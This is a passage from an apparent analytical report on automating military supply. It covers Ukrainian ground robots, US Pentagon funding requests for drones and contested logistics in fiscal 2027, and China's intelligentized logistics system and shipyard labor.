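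Some Western governments have sent robots. In October 2025, the Netherlands paid for 150 more Estonian THeMIS tracked carriers, according to the manufacturer. Ukrainian soldiers who spoke to Euromaidan Press harshly criticized foreign machines in general, saying that antennas shook loose and radio controls failed when a friendly drone flew past.

War on the Rocks argues that the robots' support system would transfer better than the robots themselves. Delta tracks missions for machines from more than 200 manufacturers, and units order replacements with the points they earn. Western armies would find this harder to set up because they buy from a few large contractors that have their own systems. An army fighting overseas would also have to bring its spare parts, mechanics and communications, whereas Ukraine fights at home, near the factories and workshops that supply its robots.

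## 2025 to 2026: United States funding and trials of uncrewed supply

While Ukraine's brigades were forming robot companies, American forces had a small resupply drone in service and some larger machines in development. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.5 billion under the heading "contested logistics" for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. That is about 60 times the whole 2026 budget of the office that was to receive it. In late November Congress had not yet agreed on defense spending for that fiscal year.

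### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

DAWG, the office that took over Replicator's drone work, received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of the request was "discretionary" money, which Congress appropriates every year. The other $53.6 billion was "mandatory" money that depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority.

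The percentage increase in DAWG's request makes the growth in funding look larger than it was. For 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defenses against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The comparable total for 2027 was a little over $70 billion, about four times as much. A Pentagon official said the new request "consolidates and expands" the department's oversight of uncrewed systems, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, so some of DAWG's increase probably came from combining money that the services used to request separately.

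The official also said that DAWG could spend the money in two years or take up to five. Over two years, $53.6 billion comes to $26.8 billion a year. Over five, it comes to $10.7 billion a year, which is less than the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026. Spending might therefore surge or stay roughly level, depending on how fast DAWG spent the money and how much the services kept in their own budgets.

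A Defense One opinion article, *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, argues that DAWG had too few contracting officers, lawyers and program managers to commit so much money in a year, and gives this as a reason for using reconciliation.

ExecutiveGov divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32 percent |
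| Defense against drones | 14.4 | 27 percent |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | 25 percent |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that work together) | 4.5 | 8 percent |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8 percent |

The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, described the money differently. He told reporters that the $53.6 billion was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", and that counter-drone technology had a separate $21 billion. Either the Pentagon split its counter-drone money between the two sums, or one of the accounts is wrong. Both accounts include contested logistics in the $53.6 billion.

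### Hegseth's $50 billion

In October 2026 Hegseth asked for about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. This is almost certainly the money already in the fiscal 2027 budget request, rounded down, although ExecutiveGov writes that it falls outside that request.

Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that the $50 billion was "in the reconciliation bill" and would go to DAWG, Project Agincourt and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, also calls it reconciliation funding. The size of the bill supports this. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists a $350 billion reconciliation request, including $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy. MeriTalk reports that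 $46 billion of that was for government-owned AI infrastructure. The remaining $56.5 billion would cover the $53.6 billion but not another $50 billion as well. ExecutiveGov may have meant only that the money was outside the regular budget.

Hegseth compared his figure with the $1.2 billion for such systems in the 2025 reconciliation law, which gives an increase of about 40-fold. The increase in DAWG's own budget is 240-fold.

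### What the logistics money would buy

The heading "contested logistics" could cover supply drones, uncrewed boats, extra fuel stores, spare parts, or better protection for depots. Only the drones and boats would take people out of the delivery.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of how the drone money as a whole would be spent. Hurst said that the $70 billion was "all going into existing systems and technologies" and that support for factories was separate. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure for the Joint Staff, said that DAWG's funds would mostly pay for rapid innovation and new capabilities. He added that the Pentagon can buy items with research money but does not typically buy a large lot of one thing. The logistics money would go to existing carriers if Hurst was right, but much of it would go to prototypes if Whitney was. The official who spoke to Task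 & Purpose said the money would also cover operations, maintenance, training and sustainment, categories that pay largely for people's work.

DAWG's director, Major General Steven Marks, said little about carrying cargo when he described the group's purpose to senators in March 2026. He called it a "proof of concept" for putting operators, engineers and buyers on one team. His statement, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026), mentions resupply only as a target of Russian drones, which were hunting artillery, logistics and resupply hubs behind Ukraine's front lines. Some of the money may therefore be meant to keep ordinary supply running under attack, with existing drivers and dockworkers.

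$13.5 billion would buy 450,000 carts at $30,000 each, roughly the price of a Ukrainian ground robot, or 270 medium uncrewed ships at the $50 million each that the Department of War wants to pay. Neither purchase is likely, but they would need very different numbers of people. If each cart needed a crew of three for every run, as the one CEPA followed did, sending out a tenth of them at once would take 135,000 people. The 270 ships would probably need thousands of port workers, mechanics and supervisors.

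### The case against one-time money

Hurst said the Pentagon put its drone plans in a reconciliation bill because the department could spend reconciliation money over a longer period, and because it suited one-time increases and rapidly changing technology.

Appropriators from the president's party disagreed. According to the Congressional Research Service, Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials that he would put priority needs in the regular budget or a supplemental bill. MeriTalk reports that House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated".

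The fullest criticism is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee argues that companies invest in research and factories when they see steady yearly funding, and that a single payment gives them no such signal. It also found that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed. The flexibility Hurst described is partly the same thing as the slowness the committee criticized.

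The committee has the better argument on uncrewed supply. A one-time payment can buy a fleet of cargo drones, but the drones need mechanics and replacement batteries every year. DAWG planned to fund maintenance and training in the early years and scale back later. If the regular budget did not then take over the cost, the drones would go into storage, as the K-MAX did when the wartime money ran out.

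### Congress by early December

The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's reconciliation requests into its regular spending bill. MeriTalk reports that the bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defenses, of which an additional $3 billion is for DAWG. The $3 billion is less than 6 percent of what the Pentagon sought for DAWG through reconciliation. If DAWG devoted the same one-quarter share of it to contested logistics, that would be about $750 million, but MeriTalk reports no requirement that it do so.

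The bill was still a proposal, and the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies to the previous year's spending. At that rate DAWG would get about $19 million a month, or less if some of its 2026 budget came from the reconciliation law. The committee notes that a stopgap does not extend that kind of money. Programs that already had reconciliation money could keep spending it. In November a deputy director of Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense, said her program was doing so, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

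Few people outside the Pentagon expected a reconciliation bill soon. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for one and expected a defense total closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion Hegseth wanted (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*, 23 November). Coons opposes the administration, but Republican appropriators had also objected to using reconciliation. At that point, DAWG had no final 2027 figure, and so neither did its contested-logistics plans.

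Hegseth had said in October that he would pursue the bill whatever happened in the November elections. The Pentagon also had a fallback. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said officials would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap drones, according to ExecutiveGov. It is unclear whether they would protect supply drones. When money is short, armed services tend to favor weapons over supply vehicles, as when the Marines did not fund the K-MAX.

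### Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would spread drones and robots through all the armed services (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to prepare the command. Its leaders want to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

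UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reports that Special Operations Command was folding DAWG into a new task force that would support Project Agincourt. Six months after requesting $54.6 billion for DAWG, the Pentagon had therefore begun to dissolve the office while still seeking the money.

The new headquarters may buy few supply machines itself, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that most buying will stay with the Army, Navy and Air Force. The article also describes an Army order of 1 October that bears more directly on supply. In it, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle directed the service to create autonomous units in several branches, including sustainment, and to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous system, including resupply watercraft, by fiscal year 2028.

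Such dates deserve caution. The Army's dates for its leader-follower trucks slipped by years before it closed the program.

The reforms would also create jobs. Project Agincourt's leaders set 4 December as the date to direct the services on robotics career fields, and Telle pointed to a warrant officer specialty that would let the Army keep soldiers with robotics skills, who would be harder to replace than truck drivers.

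### The Marines' small resupply drone

The TRV-150, a battery-powered drone with rotors at the corners of a square frame, is the smallest of the American uncrewed supply vehicles and the furthest along in adoption. The Marines began buying it in 2023. It carries up to about 150 pounds for about nine miles and flies itself between points that a Marine has set.

Peterson and Staley's model battalion in Afghanistan needed roughly 205 pounds of supplies per Marine per day. One full flight by the small drone would carry less than that, and supplying the whole battalion would take about 850 flights a day. A K-MAX could carry as much in one trip as 33 of these drones. The small drone makes more sense for things a unit needs urgently in small amounts, such as radio batteries, blood or a few boxes of ammunition.

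Marines still do nearly everything except fly the drone. They pack and attach the cargo, change the batteries, make repairs, plan the route and watch the flight. A commander decides whether the delivery is worth the risk, and someone must collect the load at the destination. Because the drone's range is nine miles, the launch crew has to be fairly close to the front, though probably in less danger than a driver on the road. A rule requiring someone to steer each drone would remove most of the benefit, because one Marine could no longer watch several at once, while a rule requiring people to load the cargo would change nothing.

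### Larger aircraft

Larger uncrewed cargo aircraft are much less advanced, although heavy ones have flown in Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service's table of selected uncrewed aircraft in the 2027 request covers fighter escorts, scouts, armed drones and a tanker, but no cargo carrier. For moving heavy loads, the Navy and Marine Corps requested crewed aircraft. *Department of the Navy Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Potter, Austin and Behning, 2026) lists 22 CH-53K heavy helicopters and 18 KC-130J transport planes.

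The tanker, the MQ-25 Stingray, is probably the most expensive American attempt at uncrewed supply. It takes off from an aircraft carrier and refuels fighters in the air. The Navy now uses other fighters for this, and Potter and colleagues say that one Stingray flight replaces several of theirs. The aircraft first flew in April 2026, after early delays. The Pentagon asked for $1.75 billion for three in 2027, including research and development, and planned to buy 29 over five years. The money was in the regular budget, and both armed services committees and the House appropriators backed the full amount, so its prospects are much better than those of the contested-logistics money.

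The Stingray frees pilots from refueling flights, but the carrier will not need fewer pilots because the Navy intends to send them on combat missions instead. Sailors still fuel, launch and repair the aircraft and move it around the deck, and operators aboard the ship supervise it. Like the fighters, the Stingray cannot fly without the deck crew.

### Supply vessels

The Marines are also testing an uncrewed cargo boat, the Autonomous Low-Profile Vessel. It sits very low in the water, like drug smugglers' boats, so radar and lookouts have trouble spotting it. It can carry two anti-ship missiles, or other stores of similar size, on voyages of around 2,000 nautical miles. Potter and colleagues class it as a "connector", a craft that takes supplies and Marines to shore, and want more connectors so that the Corps depends less on large ships that follow predictable routes. They do not say how many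 of the boats the Corps has or wants.

Marines load and launch the uncrewed boat, and someone has to meet it when it arrives. No one is aboard to clear a blocked fuel line, so a breakdown in mid-ocean may mean losing the boat and its cargo. That risk limits what commanders will send on it. Mechanics also have to do in port, before launch, all the maintenance that a crew would do at sea.

The Navy's medium uncrewed ships are larger and can carry standard containers. Potter and colleagues list resupply as one of six possible jobs for them, along with scouting, screening, deceiving, denying and striking. The reconciliation request includes $50 million for one of these ships. Even if Congress approved the money, the ship would count as automated supply only when it carried cargo for others.

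Most of the supply shipping in the request needs a crew. The Navy asked for two submarine tenders, which carry supplies and repair shops for submarines, for $4.4 billion, six landing ships that can put supplies on beaches for about $1.7 billion, one tanker for $450 million, and one used cargo ship for $130 million. Together these would cost about $6.7 billion, more than 130 times the price of the one uncrewed ship. The contested-logistics money might pay for many more uncrewed vessels, but the Navy listed and priced the crewed ships individually.

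Potter and colleagues call the merchant mariners who sail the military's cargo ships "the lifeblood of this critical capability". They expect that fleet to lose 1.3 million square feet of cargo space by 2031 as old ships retire. They propose buying younger used ships and building new ones, which would also need mariners. None of the uncrewed craft they describe could take over moving an army's vehicles across an ocean.

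### Driverless trucks

Trucks have made the least visible progress since the Army closed its leader-follower program. The competition for a commercial replacement has a minimum goal of 50 converted trucks, fewer than one company at Fort Polk had with the earlier system.

The Congressional Research Service lists 447 light tactical vehicles, 395 medium trucks and 189 heavy trucks in the 2027 request, for about $870 million in total. All of them have a driver's seat, though the Army could add autonomy kits later, as it did at Fort Polk. The National Law Review lists fires, combat vehicles, breaching equipment and watercraft among the systems Telle wants the Army to field faster, but not trucks. His autonomous sustainment units might still use trucks.

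Until uncrewed trucks are in service, soldiers load, drive, guard and repair the Army's convoys. The earlier design would still need a crew in the first truck.

### Requests, money, tests and deliveries

These programs are at four different stages, though public discussion often treats them alike. The $13.5 billion request shows that senior officials think supplying forces under attack is a serious problem, but it would be evidence of automation only if they also said what they meant to buy and Congress funded it.

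Money that Congress has provided is better evidence, but the sums are small. DAWG's $225.9 million for 2026 is less than 2 percent of the logistics request, and Marks' account suggests that DAWG spent most of it on weapons and the software to run them rather than on supply. The Army's leader-follower program also showed that funding does not guarantee delivery.

The military may not buy a machine even after it has been shown to work. The K-MAX worked in a war, but the Marines never bought a fleet. The Stingray's first flight is a much earlier stage of testing. It shows that the aircraft can fly, but not yet that a carrier can rely on it for fuel.

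Only fielded machines that regularly carry part of a unit's supplies are evidence that supply is being automated. The Ukrainian army meets that standard for the last few kilometers, although people drive the robots. The American military has the small Marine drone in service, but it carries too little to replace trucks. A count of its deliveries, and of the truck trips they made unnecessary, would be better evidence than any of the budget figures.

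Congress could still act to keep people in the supply chain by attaching conditions to the contested-logistics money, since officials have yet to say what it would buy. It could require a person at the loading point, for example, or a minimum number of trained mechanics per fleet. These conditions would cost little while the fleets are small. Once the services had bought thousands of machines and cut the crews they replaced, meeting the same conditions would mean recruiting and training people again.

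## 2016 to 2026: China's intelligentized logistics and arms production

China reorganized its military supply system before automating it. In September 2016 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, created the Joint Logistic Support Force. It took over depots, hospitals, fuel pipelines and transport units from the old regional commands, and it runs them through five support centers. Defense One's *Inside China’s nascent, AI-powered military logistics system* describes a single network for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force, with plans that draw on data from units, bases and civilian contractors. The hardest task PLA planners prepare for is supplying an invasion of Taiwan while an enemy sinks ships and bombs airfields.

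### What "intelligentized" means

Chinese military texts divide modernization into three overlapping tasks. Mechanization, a goal since the 1950s, meant engines and armor. Informatization, which the PLA added at the end of the twentieth century, meant linking units through computers and networks. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* reports that the authorities later added intelligentization and declared mechanization "basically accomplished". *The Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a text from China's National Defense University, treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. It links the term to AI, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations, as Mayer explains in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025).

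In 2018, several senior PLA logistics officers proposed combining drones with networked sensors in an "intelligentized" supply chain so that officers could anticipate what units needed. Tirk and Green (2021), in *Sustaining China's Sovereignty Claims*, found that PLA commentators complained that year about the lack of official guidance on how to build one.

In this usage, a depot is informatized when it tracks its stock by computer, and becomes intelligentized when software predicts what units will need or decides what to send them. Much of what the PLA has shown so far is at the informatized stage.

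### Sensing: codes, depots and fuel tanks

The first of the system's three layers shows commanders what supplies they have, where they are and what is running low. In March 2026 the PLA Daily newspaper described a warehouse of a brigade in the 82nd Group Army. Each item has a radio tag with a unique electronic code, and scanners record the item whenever it enters or leaves. During an exercise, Second-Class Sergeant Zhang Meng typed in a request for parts and the screen showed which shelf held them. Soldiers from a repair unit followed the screen's directions, loaded the parts and drove them to equipment with simulated damage. The system also monitors storage conditions and issues a warning when stocks run low.

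The newspaper compared it to a smart steward, but the Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian research body, points out that the brigade's warehouse was neither AI-run nor uncrewed. The tags saved the sergeant from having to search for items, but he still ran the store, and other soldiers did the lifting and driving.

The PLA has also set up public warehouses where visiting units borrow tents, generators and office equipment instead of bringing their own. By late 2024 the prototypes held more than 100,000 items and had processed nearly 80,000 loans, according to Defense One. These are among the few usage figures for any part of the system. The warehouses probably save more labor than the tags do, because units don't have to pack, haul and unpack a whole camp at each rotation. That saving comes from sharing equipment and would exist with paper records too.

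Fuel depots have gone furthest in automating monitoring. The Military Oil Internet-of-Things Platform, a network of sensors in storage tanks, continuously records how much fuel arrives, remains and leaves, and uploads the figures for commanders. It can replace the periodic tank checks that staff used to make, but it does not pump fuel or drive tankers.

### Scheduling: the Xueyu app and the approvals it avoids

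The second layer matches orders to stock and transport. Units in Tibet place orders through an app called Xueyu, and a central platform pools them and plans the deliveries. The platform can put urgent orders first and share out scarce trucks, aircraft and warehouse space. In April 2021 the Chinese defense ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, announced an app for getting fresh food to troops on the plateau, which may be the same one. dineshchandra01's *New APP developed to boost fresh food supply for plateau troops* (2021), a blog reprint of his statement, mentions pilot purchasing schemes around Lhasa and Shigatse.

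Pooling orders can save drivers without driverless trucks. Suppose five posts along one road each order 400 kilograms of food on the same day. Separate deliveries would take five crews, but a scheduler who sees all five orders can send one truck with two tons. AI could improve on this by forecasting orders or finding better routes. The Strategist's *China's military AI logistics* (2026) reports that the PLA is applying AI to both, and to predicting breakdowns. Public accounts don't identify an algorithm or report how often officers overrule one, so outsiders can't tell how much of the matching is done by AI and how much by a dispatcher working from online orders.

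A rule change may have mattered more. Since 2025 the PLA has run pilot programs in which units draw supplies from nearby stores up to a quota without several layers of approval, and apply only for supplies above it. Chinascope's *PLA Introduces New Logistics Supply Model to Improve Material Support Efficiency* summarizes the PLA Daily's claim that this cuts the wait from weeks or months to days or hours. Most of the time saved probably comes from removing approvals.

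An officer could stop a delivery by withholding any of those signatures. The quota removed that officer from small orders without handing any work to a robot, so a law requiring human workers in depots or trucks would not have prevented the change. A hijacked ordering system could then release goods up to the quota as long as the depot staff kept following its instructions.

### Delivery: drones and the Mule-200

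The last layer appears most often on television. Cargo drones carry rations and parts when weather or terrain makes roads impassable, and a tracked vehicle called the Mule-200 carries ammunition beside soldiers on foot. Liu Wanlong, then commander of the Xinjiang Military District, argued in 2018 that the PLA should develop large transport drones to supply border posts when winter closes the mountain passes. A colleague at the National Defense University suggested also using them to supply islands, special forces and areas contaminated by radiation or chemicals.

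### One order from fault to delivery

The Air Force gave the most detailed account of a single delivery in January 2018, before much of the software existed. China Times' *共軍首次以民間無人機執行應急運補操演* retells it from an official report. In the exercise's scenario, an attack had damaged a radar in Yunnan and cut the road to it.

People did the sensing in the scenario, which began with a broken radar. Higher command approved the use of reserve parts from an Air Force station, and the local base scheduled the delivery by invoking an agreement with SF Express, a civilian delivery company. Soldiers drove the parts to an airport, where they and SF staff checked the packaging, attached barcodes and signed for the handover. SF staff packed six sets of parts into a drone's cargo pod.

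The drone flew to the radar station and looked for its landmark. SF staff on the ground judged the wind, brought the drone down to 300 meters by remote control and released the pod. Its parachute opened at 200 meters, and the pod landed within 50 meters of the target. Soldiers collected it a minute later. The Air Force said the journey took one hour, compared with two and a half by truck.

A second delivery that day brought snakebite serum to a radar station in Shaanxi. The drone cut a trip of at least two hours, including 70 kilometers of mountain road, to 22 minutes, though SF's plan used a ground vehicle for the first leg. A medic unloaded the serum, and the drone took off and flew back by itself.

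The PLA has shown its newer tools separately, so this modern version of the radar delivery is a reconstruction. The radar's parts would carry codes that let a clerk find them in seconds. No higher officer would need to approve a request within the quota. The platform would choose the depot and the aircraft, and a newer drone could steer itself and pick the moment to release the load. A soldier would still report the fault, and others would fetch the parts, load them, monitor the flight and collect the pod.

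### Exercises and payloads, 2018 to 2026

Tirk and Green list the exercises from 2018 to 2020. Vartanian, an analyst at the U.S. Army War College, covers those from 2024 and 2025, and Chinese state media report on the most recent ones.

| Date | Who took part | What the machines did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Air Force with delivery firms | Brought radar parts and serum to radar stations |
| July 2019 | National Defense University | Flew a long-range supply mission with a large drone |
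| July 2020 | Army Service Academy | Supplied a forward area under simulated shelling, with soldiers in powered exoskeletons |
| July 2020 | Units on the plateau | Carried medical supplies, including blood |
| September 2020 | Navy, Southern Theater | Supplied mountainous islands with more than 20 drones |
| November 2020 | Army units in Tibet | Carried food under simulated shelling with 9 drones |
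| November 2020 | Air Force, Central Theater | Dropped ammunition and medical supplies |
| August 2024 | "All-Domain" logistics competition | Delivered supplies and evacuated casualties by drone and ground vehicle |
| January 2025 | Army units in Xinjiang | Carried supplies past a damaged road with drones, robot dogs and tracked vehicles |
| September 2026 | Joint exercise in Laos | Searched for and moved casualties, delivered supplies |
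| October 2026 | Several support centers of the Joint Logistic Support Force | Used unmanned equipment in field training |

Reports of these events rarely give the weight of the cargo. Vartanian gives payloads for two drones of the types involved: about 44 pounds for the Loong5, which appeared at the 2024 competition, and 55 pounds for the Tomahawk, which is unrelated to the American missile. If 20 drones in the Navy's exercise had each carried 55 pounds, they would have lifted 1,100 pounds in total, less than half the K-MAX's average load in Afghanistan. Most of the early missions supplied a squad or a platoon.

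In the Xinjiang test, trucks stopped at a broken stretch of road, and soldiers finished the delivery with the new equipment, which included exoskeletons and an unpowered cart with springs. Tracked vehicles and drones took heavy loads such as ammunition crates, and robot dogs took lighter boxes of food. Exoskeletons let each soldier carry more, but they don't reduce the number of soldiers on the route. In an earlier broadcast, soldiers in exoskeletons carried crates totaling about 175 pounds, more than three times what the Tomahawk drone can lift.

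Some of the aircraft are ordinary civilian products. A drone that dropped ammunition to soldiers of the 83rd Group Army was a crop sprayer for sale on a Chinese shopping site, according to Majumdar and Parakala in *China repurposes commercial UAVs for military resupply missions*. The unit had fitted a box with flaps underneath. A soldier can steer the drone or program its route.

LUCA, a much larger drone from the state-owned arms maker Norinco, first flew in March 2026 and completed its first airdrop test in November. Norinco says it carries 3.5 tons, more than the K-MAX could lift at sea level, and its reported range is 3,000 kilometers. Global Times' *China's 7-ton-class logistics drone completes airdrop test, advancing intelligent delivery capabilities* describes optical sensors that measure the wind and software that chooses when to push the pallet out. Automating wind measurement is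 useful because a K-MAX crashed in Afghanistan in 2013 partly because its crew expected the wind from the wrong direction.

Norinco also says that LUCA can finish its mission without help from the ground, even if it loses its data link. In the test, a ground station monitored the whole flight and the link held, so the published account doesn't show how the drone behaves without one. As with Ukraine's ground robots, a rule that a person must approve each drop would matter only if the link failed. Norinco is still seeking airworthiness certification. In Global Times' *State media highlights military potential*, commentators propose using the drone to supply beachheads, but the developers plan to start with parcels, disaster relief and border posts.

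### What is in regular use

The public warehouses are in regular use, and the fuel platform and Xueyu seem to be as well. The evidence for drones is weaker. In October 2020 a defense ministry spokesman said that drones were bringing hot food to border patrols at high altitude. He was describing a service rather than a drill, but he did not say how many flights had been made. Ukraine, by contrast, publishes monthly totals for its ground robots.

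The wording of the 2026 reports suggests that uncrewed delivery is still a novelty. China Military Online's *PLA Joint Logistic Support Force Conducts Comprehensive Field Training* (2026) calls unmanned equipment "a highlight" of the October training. The exercise in Laos was the "first systematic deployment" of unmanned rescue equipment, more than eight years after the Air Force's first trial, and a participant summed up its principle as "human-led, unmanned-assisted" (Global Times' *China-Laos 'Peace Train-2026' drills* (2026)). In mid-2026 the Joint Logistic Support Force assessed one of its brigades on conventional tasks, namely fuel supply, care of the wounded, loading and unloading, and receiving and issuing ammunition, according to China Military Online's *Joint Logistic Support Brigade in Combat-oriented Assessment* (2026).

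The force's hospital drones still need people on the ground. Its 967th Hospital has drilled with small cargo drones and robot dogs, but Global Times' *China develops drone capable of injecting emergency medication into wounded personnel* quotes a military researcher who says researchers in his field have yet to work out how to get a wounded soldier onto a drone.

In 2021 Tirk and Green listed signs that would show real adoption, such as technical standards for supply drones, formal guidance to brigade commanders, and use by the Joint Logistic Support Force in large joint exercises. The October 2026 training, which involved several support centers and troops from other services, comes close to the last of these. The closest thing to formal guidance is a set of new PLA cooking manuals that specify the ingredients of 136 regional dishes to the gram. *From Kitchen to Combat Power* (Arostegui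 2026) describes these manuals and recent drills in which drones and ground vehicles carried the standardized meals to the trenches in insulated containers.

The cooking manuals may do more than the drones to make people replaceable. They are meant to make a meal turn out the same whoever cooks it, so a unit could replace a cook almost at once, much as Hadrian hopes to replace a factory operator with someone who has had a month's training.

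The number of articles about this equipment is a poor guide to how much of it the PLA has. RAND reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA journals and newspapers and found that AI in logistics appears frequently in official coverage, which is good evidence of what the leadership wants. American and Australian analyses add expertise but seldom new observations. Defense One's account relies on the People's Daily and the PLA Daily, and The Strategist describes the same exercises and fuel platform, so if the PLA Daily exaggerated, all of them would probably be wrong. The newspaper has reason to exaggerate, to deter Taiwan and please superiors, but also reason to hide what works best. None of this coverage gives the number of soldiers in a depot or transport unit before and after the new equipment arrived.

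### Delivery companies and the people who work for them

As far as published evidence shows, the PLA has moved more supply work to civilians than to robots. In October 2017 the Air Force's logistics department signed a five-year agreement with several delivery companies. It covered transport, warehouse management, procurement, data sharing and research. By January 2018, the Air Force was studying ten kinds of cooperation, including deliveries to remote units, aviation fuel and a shared drone fleet.

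JD Logistics, the delivery arm of an online retailer, said in 2021 that it handled more than 60 percent of the orders on the PLA's online purchasing site. It was also helping to put codes on supplies before they reached the military, so some of the sensing layer's work happens in a company warehouse. SF and Deppon add heavy freight, refrigerated transport and links between road, rail and air, with far more capacity than military trucks.

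At first, the companies also knew more about drones than the Air Force did. By the end of July 2017, JD's civilian drone service had made 1,083 flights, averaging about nine kilometers each, and delivered 8,086 orders. In the January 2018 exercise, SF employees loaded the pod and steered the drone that dropped it.

The use of civilian companies in military logistics has mixed effects on the argument about human chokepoints. Civilian couriers, warehouse workers and drone operators, who are not under military discipline, could now hold up military supplies by refusing to work. But the companies could give the job to other staff, and the state could order the companies to do so. Civilian workers would also make poor witnesses because, like the Amazon warehouse staff in the example, they may not know what a coded box is for.

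Automation could also reach the military through the companies it contracts with. If JD installed robots to make shopping deliveries cheaper, the PLA would depend on fewer people without having decided to. A law or treaty that set staffing only for military depots would not cover this, and one that applied to every firm with a military contract would cover much of China's parcel trade.

Dependence on companies is also a military weakness. The Strategist contrasts China's approach with American plans, which rely more on scattered stocks and military-controlled supply near the front. Defense One predicts that the shared platforms and data centers will become targets. If an attack shut down the ordering platform, depots could still issue goods by hand, as long as they had kept enough staff who knew how.

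### Shipyards: nine outsourced workers for each employee

Chinese shipyards completed 63.6 percent of the world's new tonnage and took 81.8 percent of new orders in the first nine months of 2026, according to PortNews' *Chinese welding robot completes 4.36 km of welds at Wuchang Shipbuilding*. The ships are overwhelmingly merchant vessels, but some of the yards, including Jiangnan in Shanghai, also build for the navy.

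HK01's *全球訂單佔70%卻招不到年輕人* reports the findings of Feng Ni, a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who studied 15 shipyards over a year. The average age on the shop floor is 41, fewer than a quarter of workers are under 35, and about 95 percent of recruits have no experience. Yards commonly have nine outsourced workers for each direct employee, and about 30 percent of the outsourced workers leave every year.

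That means a yard with 100 workers loses at least 27 a year, almost twice the voluntary rate at Ingalls in Mississippi. So high turnover does not by itself stop a country from building ships quickly. Chinese yards seem to cope by hiring on a huge scale. The outsourcing system lets a yard double its labor in a good year and shed it in a bad one. But skills suffer because labor agencies have little reason to train people who will leave. One production manager said that workers who used to propose solutions now wait for instructions.

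The foremen of outsourced workers have some power in the yards. Some move their gangs between yards, put them on the sections that are easiest or pay best, and leave the hard sections waiting, which causes a small stoppage each time. A yard can therefore have thousands of workers on site and still not control its labor supply.

### Robots in the yards

Chinese shipyards use robots, and state media often report new ones. At Jiangnan, robots fix studs and insulation panels inside the tanks of gas carriers. People's Daily's *Innovation powers Shanghai's Changxing Island into world-class shipbuilding hub* says the robots replaced dangerous work at height and doubled efficiency. If that work took a tenth of a ship's labor hours, the robots would save 5 percent of the total. In another workshop, senior welder Li Taotao lay on his side in a steel structure barely wider than an arm while a researcher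 took notes so that she could program a robot to copy him.

The most exact figures come from PortNews, which reports that a welding robot from Shenzhen Lide Robots started work at Wuchang Shipbuilding in September 2026 and produced its first acceptable part seven days after it arrived. By the time of a trade fair in late October, it had completed 4,358 meters of welds, with more than 420 meters in its best reported shift. The total equals about ten shifts at that pace, so the robot probably spent much of its first weeks idle or running well below its best. It worked on small assemblies, which are among the easier parts of a ship to automate. In July a different Chinese start-up claimed, without giving output figures, that its AI welding robot was at work in more than ten factories making ships, steel structures and bridges, according to Xinhua's *At your service* (2026).

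Zhang Yifei, a chief technician with almost 50 years in a shipyard, told HK01 that uneven seams limit welding robots in Chinese yards, as they do in American ones. The seams are uneven partly because different teams weld a ship's sections at different currents and voltages. Robots can recognize a seam on flat panels, but they fail on large assemblies because the arc flickers and the delay between the camera's picture and the robot's next movement is long enough to misplace the weld. Zhang expects engineers to solve this eventually, but he sees no workable automation yet for fitting out cabins and installing pipes.

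People in the industry estimate that automation could replace at most 30 to 40 percent of current labor within eight to ten years, which HK01 calls optimistic. By the formula for remaining labor, the same workforce could then build 1.4 to 1.7 times as many ships. But many of the most skilled workers will retire within five to eight years. If the yards lost 30 percent of their workers and robots saved 30 percent of the hours, output would not change. Automation would then fill vacancies, as in American yards, and the yards would need their remaining workers as much as before.

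The researcher Zhao Zhongxia imagines welders steering robots in the hull from air-conditioned rooms. Remote operation might attract young people who will not work in compartments at 50 degrees Celsius. Yards would still need welders, but could hire them in any city with a good connection. Ma (2026), in *Chinese robotics is quietly cornering a new niche. How will shipyards benefit?*, describes climbing robots that could take over dangerous maintenance. Both uses are still mostly prospects.

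### Scale, wages or automation

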